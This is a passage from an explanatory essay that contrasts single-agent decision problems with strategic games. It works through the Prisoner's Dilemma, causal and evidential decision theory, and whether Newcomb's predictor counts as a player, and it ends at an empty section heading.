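# Single-agent and multi-agent decision problems: when cooperative reasoning applies

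## Decision problems, games and what makes someone a player

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when you do not control everything that affects the result. When you decide whether to carry an umbrella, for example, the chance of rain does not depend on your choice or on anyone's guess about it. Game theory is the study of choices like whether to bluff at poker. A bluff works only if your opponent folds, and you cannot make her fold. Her decision, unlike the chance of rain, depends on how often she thinks you bluff, and she knows that you are trying to work out what she thinks.

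Most choices are clearly either single-agent decision problems or games between several agents, but a few well-known puzzles are harder to classify. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has either put money in a box or left it empty, based on its forecast of what you will do. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. Philosophers usually present both as problems for a single chooser, but each includes a second participant, and philosophers disagree about whether that participant is a player with its own aims or a fixed part of the situation. The answer matters because some arguments for cooperating apply only with a particular kind of partner.

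### Choosing against a fixed background

A decision problem has acts (the things you can do), states (ways the world might be that you do not choose), outcomes (what each act brings about in each state), probabilities for the states, and utilities, which are numbers for how much you value each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

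EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(act, state)

In a single-agent decision problem, fixed rules or probabilities describe everything outside the chooser. Suppose you are deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is worth 8 in any weather, since you stay dry but have to lug it about. Leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving it is worth an average of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so carrying it is better. If the chance of rain is below 20%, leaving it is better.

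Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that started game theory as a discipline, uses Robinson Crusoe to show what a single-agent decision problem leaves out. Crusoe has a stock of goods and has to use it to satisfy his wants as fully as he can. He controls every variable that matters except things like the weather, which a footnote treats as purely statistical, so he can take averages over it. His difficulties are technical. Someone who trades with other people faces a different problem, because his result also depends on what they do, and each of them is trying to maximise something else. Von Neumann and Morgenstern call this a "peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems". Crusoe's data are "dead", whereas the trader's include prices, which result from other people's decisions, and those decisions depend in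 part on what the others expect of him.

They claim that the trader cannot describe other people's choices by statistical assumptions, because the others follow rational principles just as he does. That is too strong, since many later game theorists let a player put probabilities on her opponents' strategies and choose the best reply to them. A weaker version of the claim still holds, which is that these probabilities come from a different source than those of natural events. You can get the chance of rain from weather records, but to get the chance that a poker opponent folds, you have to think through what she believes about you. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* calls events that come from outside the players' reasoning "exogenous" and likelihoods that the reasoning itself generates "endogenous".

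The two ways of choosing are usually called parametric and strategic. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the social theorist Elster applied these terms to evolution as well as to people. In parametric choice, you take your surroundings as given and do the best you can. In strategic choice, each side must consider how the other is reasoning about it. Elster thinks that only humans are capable of strategic choice. He allows the word "quasi-strategic" where a species' surroundings consist of other species that are also evolving, because the organisms adapt to one another but natural selection cannot forgo a small gain now for a larger one later.

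### What a pursuer adds

In a game, two or more players make choices, and each player's best choice can depend on what the others choose. A formal description of a game lists the players, the strategies available to each, and each player's payoff from every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that covers every point at which the player might have to move. Outside game theory, people call much the same thing a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation rather than a single act.

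*Game Theory*, Don Ross's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates how much a second player can change a decision. Three bridges cross a river. One is safe, one carries a 10% chance of death from falling rocks, and one carries a 20% chance of death from cobras. If you are alone, you take the safe bridge. Even if it is a day's walk upstream, you only have to weigh the walk against the danger, because the rocks and cobras don't respond to being studied by concealing how they usually behave.

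Now suppose that you are a fugitive, and a pursuer with a gun is waiting on the far bank. She shoots you if she has picked the bridge you use, and otherwise you get past her. The safe bridge is the obvious choice, so she will expect you there. That seems to favour the rocks, but she can follow this reasoning as well as you can, and so on round. These are your chances of surviving:

| | She waits at the safe bridge | She waits at the rocks | She waits at the cobras |
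|---|---|---|---|
| You take the safe bridge | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| You risk the rocks | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| You risk the cobras | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

No pair of definite choices is stable here, because she wants to be wherever you cross and you want to cross where she isn't. The game does have a Nash equilibrium in which both sides randomise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. If you care only about surviving and she cares only about your not surviving, you take the safe bridge with probability 36/121 (about 30%), the rocks with 40/121 (33%) and the cobras with 45/121 (37%). She waits at the safe bridge with probability 49/121, at the rocks with 41/121 and at the cobras with 31/121. Every bridge then gives you the same chance of getting across alive, 72/121 or roughly 60%, and she does equally well wherever she waits.

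So the fugitive should most often use the bridge that a lone traveller would rank last. The rocks and snakes are as dangerous as before, and the only difference is that someone now wants to kill the fugitive and is thinking about what the fugitive will do.

### Three tests for a player

A participant is a player if it has options, prefers some outcomes to others, and chooses based on what it expects you to do. These conditions distinguish the pursuer from the cobras. An inert participant follows a fixed rule and would not change its behaviour to serve any aim of its own.

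Ross's *Game Theory* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists similar requirements. An economically rational player can rank outcomes, work out which actions lead to which outcomes, and select the action that does best given what the other players do. Ross applies these requirements broadly. A player need not deliberate, and it may be a bear, a bee, a firm or a country, as long as it had some alternative action available. An earlier version of the entry adds that what counts as "available" depends on the purpose of the analysis, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. Some researchers have proposed formal tests for agency, and theorists can rewrite many games as decision problems, so nobody should expect the three questions to settle every case.

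The tests of options, preferences and expectations help with easy cases such as a thermostat. It can switch the heating on or off, and it can be described as wanting the room at 20 degrees, so it arguably passes the first two tests. It fails the third because it responds in the same way whatever your intentions or past behaviour. If you open a window and the room cools, the heating comes on, whatever your reason for opening it. If you hold a cup of hot tea against the sensor every evening, the heating goes off every evening, however long you keep doing it. You do have to plan around a thermostat, and its behaviour depends on yours, but you only need to know its rule to predict how it will respond.

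A good chess opponent meets all the criteria, since she has options and preferences, and her moves depend on what she expects you to do. But she can fail one criterion while meeting the others. If she is in check with a single legal reply, she wants to win and can see what you are planning, but she has no options, so you can compute what she will do just as you would with the thermostat. If she doesn't care who wins and moves pieces at random, she has options but no preferences, and a probability distribution is the right model of her. If she plays her first twelve moves from a memorised opening, she has options and wants to win, but her expectations about you don't affect her moves until the opening ends. Whether someone is a player therefore depends on which choice you are considering, as the same person may not be a player on move twelve but become one on move thirteen.

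A participant can also pass every test for being a player without requiring others to choose strategically. In a perfectly competitive market, each seller is too small for her output to affect the price, so economists let her treat everyone else as a passive part of her environment. Von Neumann and Morgenstern described the traders in such a theory as acting like many Robinson Crusoes. They were wary of the theory because large numbers of traders may form a few coalitions, which would make the problem strategic again. Where the assumption does hold, a shopper can largely treat a posted price as outside her control.

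### The Prisoner's Dilemma and dominance

The best-known game in the literature on cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two people must each cooperate or defect, and neither knows what the other is doing. In each cell your payoff comes before the other player's:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If she defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way. Under the principle of dominance, you should choose an act that is better whatever the state of the world, so you defect. She has the same reasons, so she defects too, and you both get 1 when you could both have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. This argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, so it also holds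 for the 3, 2, 1 and 0 used in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The sizes of the payoffs start to matter when probabilities are involved.

Ross finds the same reasoning, with many more players, in a story about the Battle of Delium that some commentators read into Plato, though he admits this reading is probably anachronistic. A soldier is waiting for the enemy to attack. If his side is going to hold the line, it will very likely hold without him. If the line is going to break, he will die for nothing by staying. Either way he does better to run, and once every soldier works this out, they all run and lose the battle without a fight.

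The Prisoner's Dilemma is an odd example of a game because a player's best choice doesn't depend on what the other player does. Each player's payoff does depend on it, which is the only requirement for a strategic situation in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (Pacuit and Roy, 2025). But defecting would still give a higher payoff than cooperating if the other player were replaced with a biased coin, whatever the bias, so the dominance argument doesn't rely on the other player being a person.

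The dominance argument assumes that the states are independent of the acts. A student might reason that she will either pass the exam or fail it, and that in both cases she would rather not have spent the week studying, so by dominance she should not study. This reasoning fails because studying affects whether she passes. Everyone agrees that dominance is only safe when the states are independent of the acts, but the two main theories of rational choice disagree about which kind of independence is required.

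Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Its followers hold fixed whatever the act cannot influence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that includes the choice of the other player, who is in another room. Let q be your probability that she cooperates. Defecting is then worth 5q + (1 − q) and cooperating is worth 3q, so defecting is better by 1 + q, whatever the value of q.

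Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Its followers use the probability of each state given that you perform the act. Suppose you think the other player is 90% likely to choose as you do. Then cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so an evidential decision theorist cooperates. The two theories agree about the umbrella, because packing one neither causes rain nor gives you any evidence about rain beyond the forecast.

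### Four grounds for cooperating

Cooperative reasoning favours an act that is individually worse, taken alone, because of how others will choose or respond. It can rest on at least four different grounds:

- The other will reciprocate: she will treat you later as you treat her now.
- The other will probably choose alike: she reasons much as you do, so your cooperating is a sign that she is cooperating too.
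- The two of you form a team: you both ask what *we* should do, and the best thing for us is that both cooperate.
- The other responds to your policy: she has seen or foreseen what you would do, and she acts on that.

Reciprocity needs a participant who moves after you and whose move depends on yours. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example in the spirit of the political philosopher Thomas Hobbes. You help me build my house, and I promise to help with yours. Once my house is finished, I gain nothing by helping you unless I have something to fear or hope for from you afterwards. So if the other participant is a player, reciprocity also needs a future that she cares about. A machine that simply copies your last move doesn't need one. Cooperating with that machine can benefit you greatly, but it does so in the same way as watering tomatoes, so the problem is a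 single-agent one.

The correlation argument is that the other party will probably choose as you do. It requires only that each party's choice be evidence about the other's. The other party need not want anything or know that you exist. Superrationality is an extreme version, for players who assume that equally rational people must reach the same answer. The argument persuades only those who count such evidence as a reason to act, which followers of EDT do and followers of CDT do not.

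Team reasoning requires the most of the other participant. She must have options, care how well the two of you do as a pair, and ask what the two of you should do, so an inert participant cannot be a member of a team in this sense. If she asks only what she herself should do, you get 0.

The last ground requires that the other participant be able to observe or predict your policy before she acts. Often this works through commitment, or fixing your later act in advance so that others can respond to it. In Ross's telling, Cortez burned his ships on landing in Mexico and made sure the Aztecs saw him do it. His own men now had to fight, and the Aztecs withdrew because they concluded that such a confident commander must have good reason for his confidence. The Aztecs were players, and they withdrew to serve their own ends. But a mechanism with no ends of its own would give you the same kind of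 reason to have the right policy if it scanned your intentions and paid out by a fixed rule.

The cooperation described above falls outside what economists call "cooperative game theory", which covers games where players can make binding agreements before they play, such as contracts that a court will enforce. Enforcement removes the dilemma by changing the payoffs. If a court fines every defector 3 units, defecting yields 2 instead of 5 against a cooperator and −2 instead of 1 against a defector, so cooperating becomes the dominant act. Hobbes wanted a sovereign for much the same reason. The prisoners have no court to enforce a promise between them, so they need one of the four grounds above to cooperate.

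## Newcomb's problem: whether the predictor counts as a player

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Nozick asks you to imagine a being, perhaps from another planet, and to suppose you have enormous confidence in its power to predict your choices. It has often predicted them correctly and, as far as you know, never incorrectly. It has also correctly predicted what other people, many of them like you, would do in the choice you are about to face.

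There are two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the second. Before you choose, the predictor puts the million in the second box if it predicts that you will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that you will take both or decide at random.

Taking only the second box is called one-boxing, and taking both is called two-boxing. Opinion has been split ever since. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% chose both boxes and 31% chose one. Readers of *Scientific American* favored one box. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 column that is mostly a long letter from Nozick, reports that in the first 148 replies to an earlier column on the problem, 89 readers would take one box and 37 would take both. Of the rest, five proposed to cheat and most thought that the conditions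 of the problem were impossible or inconsistent.

### How accurate the being has to be

The case for one-boxing is that one-boxers nearly always find a million dollars and two-boxers nearly always find an empty box. Let *a* be the probability that the being has predicted your choice correctly, and suppose for now that it is the same whichever choice you make. If each dollar is worth as much to you as the last, then:

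EU(one box) = a × 1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = a × 1,000 + (1 − a) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000a

These are equal when 2,000,000a = 1,001,000, which gives a = 0.5005, so one-boxing is worth more even if the being is barely more accurate than a coin toss. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) replaces Nozick's "enormous confidence" with a record of 90%, which makes one-boxing worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000.

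Lewis (1979) gives a more general formula in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. Let *r* be the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. One-boxing has the higher expected utility when the being's average accuracy is above (1 + r)/2. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, *r* is 0.001. If the small prize were $100,000 instead, the being would need an average accuracy above 0.55.

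The average here is taken over two numbers, the being's accuracy about people who one-box and its accuracy about people who two-box, so it can differ from the being's overall record. Suppose the being predicts one-boxing for everybody. It is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so its average accuracy is 0.5. In a town where nearly everyone one-boxes, its overall record would be almost perfect, but you should still take both boxes, because the million is there whatever you do. So you need to know that the being can tell one-boxers from two-boxers.

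### The argument for both boxes

The being has already either put the million in the second box or left it out, and nothing you do now can change that.

| | The second box holds the million | The second box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| You take only the second | $1,000,000 | $0 |

You get $1,000 more by taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, so by dominance you should take both. Causal decision theorists usually accept this argument, and Nozick and Lewis both favored it.

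Many of Nozick's correspondents replied that anyone convinced by the dominance argument would end up with $1,000, because the predictor would have foreseen their choice. They took two-boxing for an attempt to outwit the predictor, which Nozick thought was too simple a view. Two-boxers expect the predictor to be right and the second box to be empty, and they point out that if it is empty, taking it alone would get them nothing.

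Another common reply was that dominance holds only when the states are independent of the acts, as the example of the student who refuses to study for her exam shows. In Newcomb's problem, your choice is strong evidence about what is in the box. Nozick had considered this reply in 1969 and rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and T did not carry the gene for it. The same gene gives people a tendency towards scholarly life. The man would slightly prefer being an academic to playing professional baseball, but becoming an academic would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die young himself. Nozick thought it would be "perfectly wild" for him to play baseball for this reason, since his career makes no difference to who his father was.

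Nozick admitted in a footnote to the 1969 paper that the example has a flaw. The man's preference for academic life seems to be as good a sign of the gene as his choosing it, so he has already had the bad news by the time he chooses. Nozick also warned that an easy case cannot settle a hard one, because whatever makes the hard case hard might also be a reason to decide it differently. Still, the example has the same two arguments as Newcomb's problem, one from evidence and one from dominance, with a gene in place of the predictor.

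### Where the predictor appears in the calculation

Gallow's *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of an essay collection, gives the predictor an unusual amount of personality. An evil genius hands you an envelope containing a cheque, which is yours to keep. You must decide whether to give her £1,000. Years ago she scanned your brain and predicted your choice. She wrote the cheque for £1,000,000 if she predicted that you would pay, and for £1,000 otherwise. She is right about 60% of the time, both about people who pay and about people who don't. Because she is evil, you want to take as much of her money as you can.

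Going by the evidence, paying leaves you with an average of £599,400 and refusing leaves you with £400,600. Her character explains why you want her money, and that is all it does. In Gallow's notation, followers of EDT and CDT choose the act A with the highest value of these two sums respectively:

EDT: Σ P(S | A) × V(S and A)

CDT: Σ P(S) × V(S and A)

Here S ranges over the states, which in this case are the predictor's two possible predictions, and V is how much you value the result. The predictor affects the calculation only through the probabilities. In Nozick's version, if *p* is your probability that the second box holds the million, a causal decision theorist values one-boxing at 1,000,000*p* and two-boxing at 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, and needs no other information about the predictor.

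Newcomb's predictor differs from the pursuer in the river-crossing example. To work out how likely the pursuer was to wait at each bridge, you had to start from her wish to kill the fugitive, and if the cobras became deadlier, her probabilities would change as well as the fugitive's. The predictor's accuracy is stipulated, and Nozick never says what the predictor stands to gain or lose. Raising the $1,000 to $10,000 therefore gives you a somewhat better reason to take both boxes, but no reason to recalculate the predictor's accuracy. Randomising protected the fugitive, but in Newcomb's problem the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects you to randomise.

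In Nozick's 1974 letter, you know the rules, the being knows that you know them, and so on. Game theorists often assume this sort of shared knowledge among players, but neither calculation uses it, except insofar as it helps explain why the being is so accurate.

### Bermúdez's case against the predictor

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2015 that this single-agent treatment is the only correct one. He was attacking Lewis's claim that each prisoner in a Prisoner's Dilemma faces a Newcomb's problem, a claim he had already criticised on other grounds in 2013. He argued that the prisoners make strategic choices, whereas someone facing Newcomb's problem makes a parametric choice, because the predictor is not a player. In his view, the predictor already knows what you will choose, doesn't strictly speaking choose anything itself, and has no preferences among the outcomes. Badici defended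 Lewis in 2023 and rejected all three claims.

The first issue is what the predictor knows. Bermúdez holds that players in a strategic game move without knowing what the others have chosen, whereas the predictor effectively does know. Badici replies that being reliable is not the same as knowing. Reliability would amount to knowledge only on a theory that counts reliably formed true beliefs as knowledge, and only if this particular prediction is true, which the problem doesn't say. Badici's reply seems right, and Bermúdez's own figures strengthen it. *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) quotes him as saying that the problem only requires an accuracy above 0.5005, and a forecaster who is right 51% of the time can hardly be said to know what you will do.

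A simpler objection is that players often know what the others have done. A chess player sees each of her opponent's moves before she answers it, and game theorists still treat chess as a game. Bermúdez's condition fits games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which neither player knows the other's choice when making their own, but it can't be a general condition on being a player. So even if the predictor did know your choice, that wouldn't disqualify it as a player.

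Bermúdez's claim that the predictor doesn't choose rests on the idea that your act directly determines what the predictor does. Badici answers that the predictor could do otherwise and that your act doesn't causally determine its prediction. Badici must be right about causation, because if taking both boxes made the million disappear, the dominance argument would fail and there would be no puzzle. The predictor responds to what you were like when it examined you, and your choice results from that same earlier state.

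It is less clear whether the predictor could do otherwise. It could have made a different prediction, but a barometer could also have given a different reading, and that isn't a choice. The predictor would have a real choice if it could predict that you would take one box and still decide to keep the million. Perhaps it could, as anyone can break a promise, but Nozick stipulates that it follows its rule, and both arguments depend on that stipulation. When it fills the box, it is therefore like the chess player in check with only one legal move. It may have chosen earlier to offer people money on these terms, but it made that decision before you arrived, so you can treat the result as given. Badici has refuted Bermúdez's reason but hasn't shown that the predictor has options that matter to you.

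### Does the predictor want to be right?

Most of the disagreement is about whether the predictor has preferences. Badici concedes that the predictor doesn't care which boxes you take, but argues that anyone playing a prediction game must prefer the outcomes in which the prediction is true. The prediction is true in two of the problem's four possible outcomes, so if Badici is right, the predictor has a preference ordering over them.

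This preference is hard to find in the problem as Nozick wrote it. In the 1969 version, he describes a being with a superb record and a rule for filling boxes. He calls the being friendly but doesn't mention any wish to be right. The 1974 version is more helpful to Badici, because there Nozick suggests imagining the being as a graduate student from another planet who is testing a theory of human psychology by measuring people's brains. Students like their theories to work, but someone who tests a theory honestly wants to find out whether it is true, and may learn more from a failed prediction than from another success. Nozick adds that the being might equally be God, but doesn't say whether God would care about predicting correctly.

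Readers add the assumption that the predictor prefers to be right, which is natural, since most good forecasters we know take some pride in being right. But accuracy alone is no evidence of such a preference, because a barometer, which has no preferences, can be very accurate.

Suppose we give the being a payoff anyway, 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. That would explain why it studies you so carefully, but not why it gives a million dollars to people it expects to take one box, since it would score the same by writing its prediction on a slip of paper. You would still have to accept the rule for filling the box as given. Once you know the rule and the being's accuracy, its payoff changes neither of the sums above. But a predictor that wanted to keep its million would have a reason to leave the box empty whatever it predicted.

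Badici also points out that people have often analysed Newcomb's problem with game theory, for example in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009). But theorists can model almost anything as the second player in a game, including the weather, so the use of game theory doesn't tell us much about the being that Nozick described.

The predictor does passably on one of the previous section's tests for a player because, unlike a thermostat, it acts on what it expects you to do. It does badly on the others because its rule leaves it no options by the time it fills the box, and Nozick gives it no preferences that would lead it to depart from the rule. It is therefore an inert participant. Bermúdez reached the right verdict, though only his point about preferences does much to support it.

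It is less clear that the verdict helps Bermúdez against Lewis. His 2015 argument was part of a long exchange with Walker, who had objected that Bermúdez's earlier criticism of Lewis assumed that the Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to resolve than Newcomb's problem. Bermúdez replied that the Prisoner's Dilemma is strategic and Newcomb's problem parametric. Walker answered that this distinction cannot support rejecting Lewis's view.

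The Prisoner's Dilemma gives Walker some support. When it is played once, CDT and EDT need only probabilities for what the other prisoner will do, just as in Newcomb's problem they need only probabilities for whether the million is in the box. The other prisoner is a player and the predictor isn't, but neither theory uses that difference to reach its answer. The difference would matter if the prisoners could make threats or meet again.

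### Putting a machine in the predictor's place

If the predictor were a player, replacing it with a machine should change the advice. Writers have made this replacement for decades without noting any change. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) lets the reader pick a genie, an alien, God or a supercomputer that scans your mind. Broadview Press' *The Paradox of Deterrence* (2011), a supplement to a textbook, uses a very smart computer but still describes it as an opponent. In Lewis's version, which goes furthest, nobody need have any beliefs about you. A computer might send a pulse of current to a machine that puts the money in the box, or people might fill the box according to the computer's output without realising that it has anything to do with your choice. As long as the accuracy and the rule for filling the box stay the same, so do the figures and both theories' answers.

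Some decision theorists think the kind of predictor matters. *Functional decision theory* (FDT) is roughly the view that you should choose as though you were setting the output of your decision process everywhere it runs, including inside a simulation of you. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes a cautious version. You start with whatever CDT recommends and depart from it only if you can find a process in the world that computes the same thing as your own decision process and you would gain by acting on the match.

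The post's advice then depends on how the prediction works. If the predictor looks for a gene that correlates 99.9% with two-boxing, you take both boxes, because your decision can't alter your genes and your genes don't compute your decision. If the predictor runs a faithful simulation of you, you take one box, because the simulation will have done the same. If the predictor is a shrewd person who goes by gut feeling, the post usually recommends taking both, because gut feeling is too loosely connected to your reasoning.

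The advice in these cases depends on how closely the prediction follows your reasoning, not on whether the predictor has aims. If anything, it is the opposite of what you would expect if one-boxing were a form of cooperation. You one-box with the simulator, which could be a machine with no aims, but usually two-box with the shrewd person, who is the predictor most like a player. The same post treats the classic problem as ordinary decision theory and uses game theory only for predictors that act on what you would have done in a situation that may never arise.

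The mechanism can matter in a different way to followers of EDT, because they may know something about what the predictor has seen. Gallow reports a 2018 argument by Bermúdez that in realistic cases, you can find out everything readily available about the prediction before you choose. Suppose the brain scan picked up a leaning towards two-boxing that you can feel in yourself. Once you have noticed the leaning, taking both boxes tells you nothing more about whether you will get the million, so P(S | A) equals P(S) and EDT recommends two-boxing too. Bermúdez reserves the name "Newcomb's problem" for cases in which the theories disagree, so he concludes that realistic cases don't qualify. His argument, if it works, applies equally to a scanner and a perceptive friend, because it depends on what you have noticed about yourself.

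### One-boxing without a partner

People often describe one-boxing as cooperating. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022) does so, following Lewis, and concludes that you should take one box if the problem will recur indefinitely and both boxes if it happens once. One-boxing has the same place in the payoff table as cooperation has in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it isn't cooperation with the predictor. You don't give up the $1,000 for the predictor's benefit, and Nozick gives no sign that it would mind if you took both boxes.

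Reciprocity can't be the reason to one-box, because the predictor makes no move after yours. If it came back every week and learned from your past choices, one-boxing today would help to fill next week's box, and even a causal decision theorist could recommend it. But you would have the same reason to one-box if the predictor were a machine that kept a tally of your choices, so this reason doesn't depend on the predictor being a player. Team reasoning doesn't support one-boxing either, since the predictor has no stake in how well the two of you do as a pair.

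That leaves the correlation between your choice and the prediction, and the being's response to your policy. The correlation is enough for a follower of EDT, because taking one box is excellent evidence that the million is there. The appeal to policy can also persuade a causal decision theorist if she considers it before the being examines her, since committing to one-boxing can then cause it to put the million in the box. Several of Nozick's correspondents saw this and said they would try to settle on one box before the being made its prediction. Some hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both, but Nozick thought this underestimated the predictor.

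Either of these reasons may justify one-boxing. But both would still apply if the predictor were a scanner wired to a cash dispenser, so a person who one-boxes for these reasons is not cooperating with anyone.

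## Newcomb's problem when the predictor has goals of its own

Nozick gave the being in his problem a rule for filling the second box but no motive for following it. If the being can instead choose whether to fill the box, cares about the outcome, and knows that you want as much money as possible, then it is clearly a player, and your best choice depends on what it wants.

Consider three such beings. An accuracy-seeker wants only to predict you correctly. Filling the box counts as predicting that you will take one box, and leaving it empty counts as predicting that you will take both. A money-saver wants to pay out as little as possible, and a benefactor wants you to have as much as possible. These are the payoffs:

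| | You receive | Accuracy-seeker | Money-saver | Benefactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box, and it is full | $1,000,000 | 1 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| You take one box, and it is empty | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You take both, and the second is full | $1,001,000 | 0 | −1,001,000 | 1,001,000 |
| You take both, and the second is empty | $1,000 | 1 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Timing also matters. You and the being might choose at the same time, neither knowing what the other has done, or the being might learn your policy before it decides what to put in the box.

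### Three aims

If you and the accuracy-seeker choose at the same time, taking both boxes earns you $1,000 more whatever it does, so you take both. The accuracy-seeker can predict this without scanning your brain, because it only has to know that you prefer more money to less. It therefore leaves the second box empty, and you get $1,000. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

If the accuracy-seeker learns your policy before deciding whether to fill the box, and you can't change your mind afterwards, you should adopt a policy of taking one box. The accuracy-seeker then fills the box in order to be right, and you get $1,000,000 instead of the $1,000 you would get with a policy of taking both. As with Nozick's being, even a causal decision theorist can favour one-boxing when choosing the policy.

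You could do slightly better by letting a machine choose for you, set to take both boxes 49% of the time, and showing the being the setting. The being's prediction has a 51% chance of being correct if it fills the box and a 49% chance if it doesn't, so it fills the box and you average $1,000,490. Nozick's being prevents this by leaving the box empty for anyone it expects to randomise. A being that seeks accuracy would lower its own chance of predicting correctly by doing the same, so it would have to commit to that policy beforehand.

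A predictor that wants only to save its money, or only to enrich you, doesn't need to predict your choice. The first leaves the opaque box empty whatever your policy is, because filling it would lose $1,000,000 whichever boxes you take. You therefore take both boxes and get $1,000. If you promised to take only the opaque box and kept your promise, you would get nothing. The second predictor fills the opaque box whatever your policy is, so you take both and get $1,001,000.

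It can be hard to tell a predictor's goal from its record. If everyone takes both boxes, an accuracy-seeker and a money-saver will both leave the opaque box empty and be right every time. To tell them apart, you would have to see what happened to someone with a known policy of taking one box. The benefactor is easier to recognise because its predictions are wrong for everyone who understands its goal.

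A being might also have mixed motives. Suppose that a correct prediction is worth V to it and that each dollar you receive is worth m, where m is negative if it begrudges you the money and positive if it wishes you well. With a known one-boxer, it gets V + 1,000,000m by filling the box and 0 by leaving it empty. With a known two-boxer, it gets 1,001,000m by filling the box and V + 1,000m by leaving it empty. Following Nozick's rule therefore serves its aims only if V is more than 1,000,000 times the size of m. For example, a being that loses a dollar for each dollar you gain would have to value a correct prediction at more than a million dollars.

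### What you can offer the being

The accuracy-seeker scores 1 whether you take one box and find the million or take both and find only $1,000. You are $999,000 better off in the first case, but it doesn't care which happens. If you offered to take one box in return for a full one, it would fill the box, but only because your offer is good evidence of what you will do. An equally honest statement that you were going to take both would please it just as much, so you have nothing to trade.

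Some predictors would care what you choose. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, argued that in certain versions, taking both boxes and predicting both is an equilibrium, but you and the predictor would each prefer that you take one box and it predicts this. To construct an example, suppose the first box contains a coin that would sell for $1,000, but that the predictor inherited from its grandmother and values at $2,000,000. The predictor would gladly pay you $1,000,000 to leave the coin. But it saves $1,000,000 by leaving the second box empty, whatever you do, and you gain $1,000 by taking the coin, whatever it does. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Sobel suggested that such versions may leave room for cooperative reasoning. Parfit's hitchhiker is a better-known puzzle in which both sides gain from a deal.

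Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, suggested that people may bring cooperative reasoning to the original problem too. She thought that cooperation is attractive in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the prisoners together have the power to bring about an outcome they agree on, and that one-boxing may be attractive because we naturally assume we share a similar power with the predictor. She considered this assumption unwarranted. Giving the predictor a wish to be right does little to support it, because such a predictor has no more interest in the million-dollar outcome than in the $1,000 one.

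### A being that may reopen the box

So far, the being has either known your policy or not known it. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb’s paradox*, covers the cases in between by giving the being a chance to change its mind after you choose. The game has three steps:

1. The being puts either nothing or the large prize, R, in the second box. It announces that R is there if and only if you are certain to take only that box.
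2. You decide what to take without knowing what the being has done. You may randomise.
3. With probability p, the being sees your decision and can change what is in the box. Otherwise the contents stay as they were.

The being scores -1 if the contents don't match its announcement and 0 otherwise. Here p is the probability you assign to the being getting this second chance, and the being knows what you believe.

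Weber works backwards from the last step. If the being gets its second chance, it avoids losing a point by filling the box if you took only that box and emptying it otherwise. Now go back to your own decision. Let r be the small prize and x whatever is in the second box at the start. Your average winnings are:

One box: (1 − p)x + pR

Both boxes: r + (1 − p)x

The term with x is the same for one-boxing and two-boxing, so you don't need to guess what the being has done. One-boxing is at least as good when pR ≥ r, or p ≥ r/R, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. At the first step, the being knows whether your p is above or below 0.001, so it fills the box if you will take one box and leaves it empty if you will take both. In equilibrium, it is always right and never has to change anything.

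For example, suppose you think there is a 1% chance (p = 0.01) that the being can reopen the box. It fills the box at the start, and you get $1,000,000 by taking one box or an average of $991,000 by taking both. If you put the chance at 0.05%, it leaves the box empty. Taking one box is then worth an average of $500, and taking both is worth $1,000. These chances are far below 0.5005, the accuracy at which a follower of EDT starts to one-box, because p measures how likely it is that your act can still affect what is in the box, rather than how accurate the prediction is.

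Weber also considers a being that doesn't know what you believe. If people's values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one person in 1,000 falls below the threshold, so a being that assumes everyone is above it will be right 99.9% of the time. That matches the usual story, even though the being can't tell one-boxers from two-boxers. It could use threats to make the remaining sceptics take one box. If the most sceptical person puts p at 0.0001, a $9,000,000 penalty for getting caught taking both boxes is just enough to make her take one.

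### Gamblers, cautious people and machines

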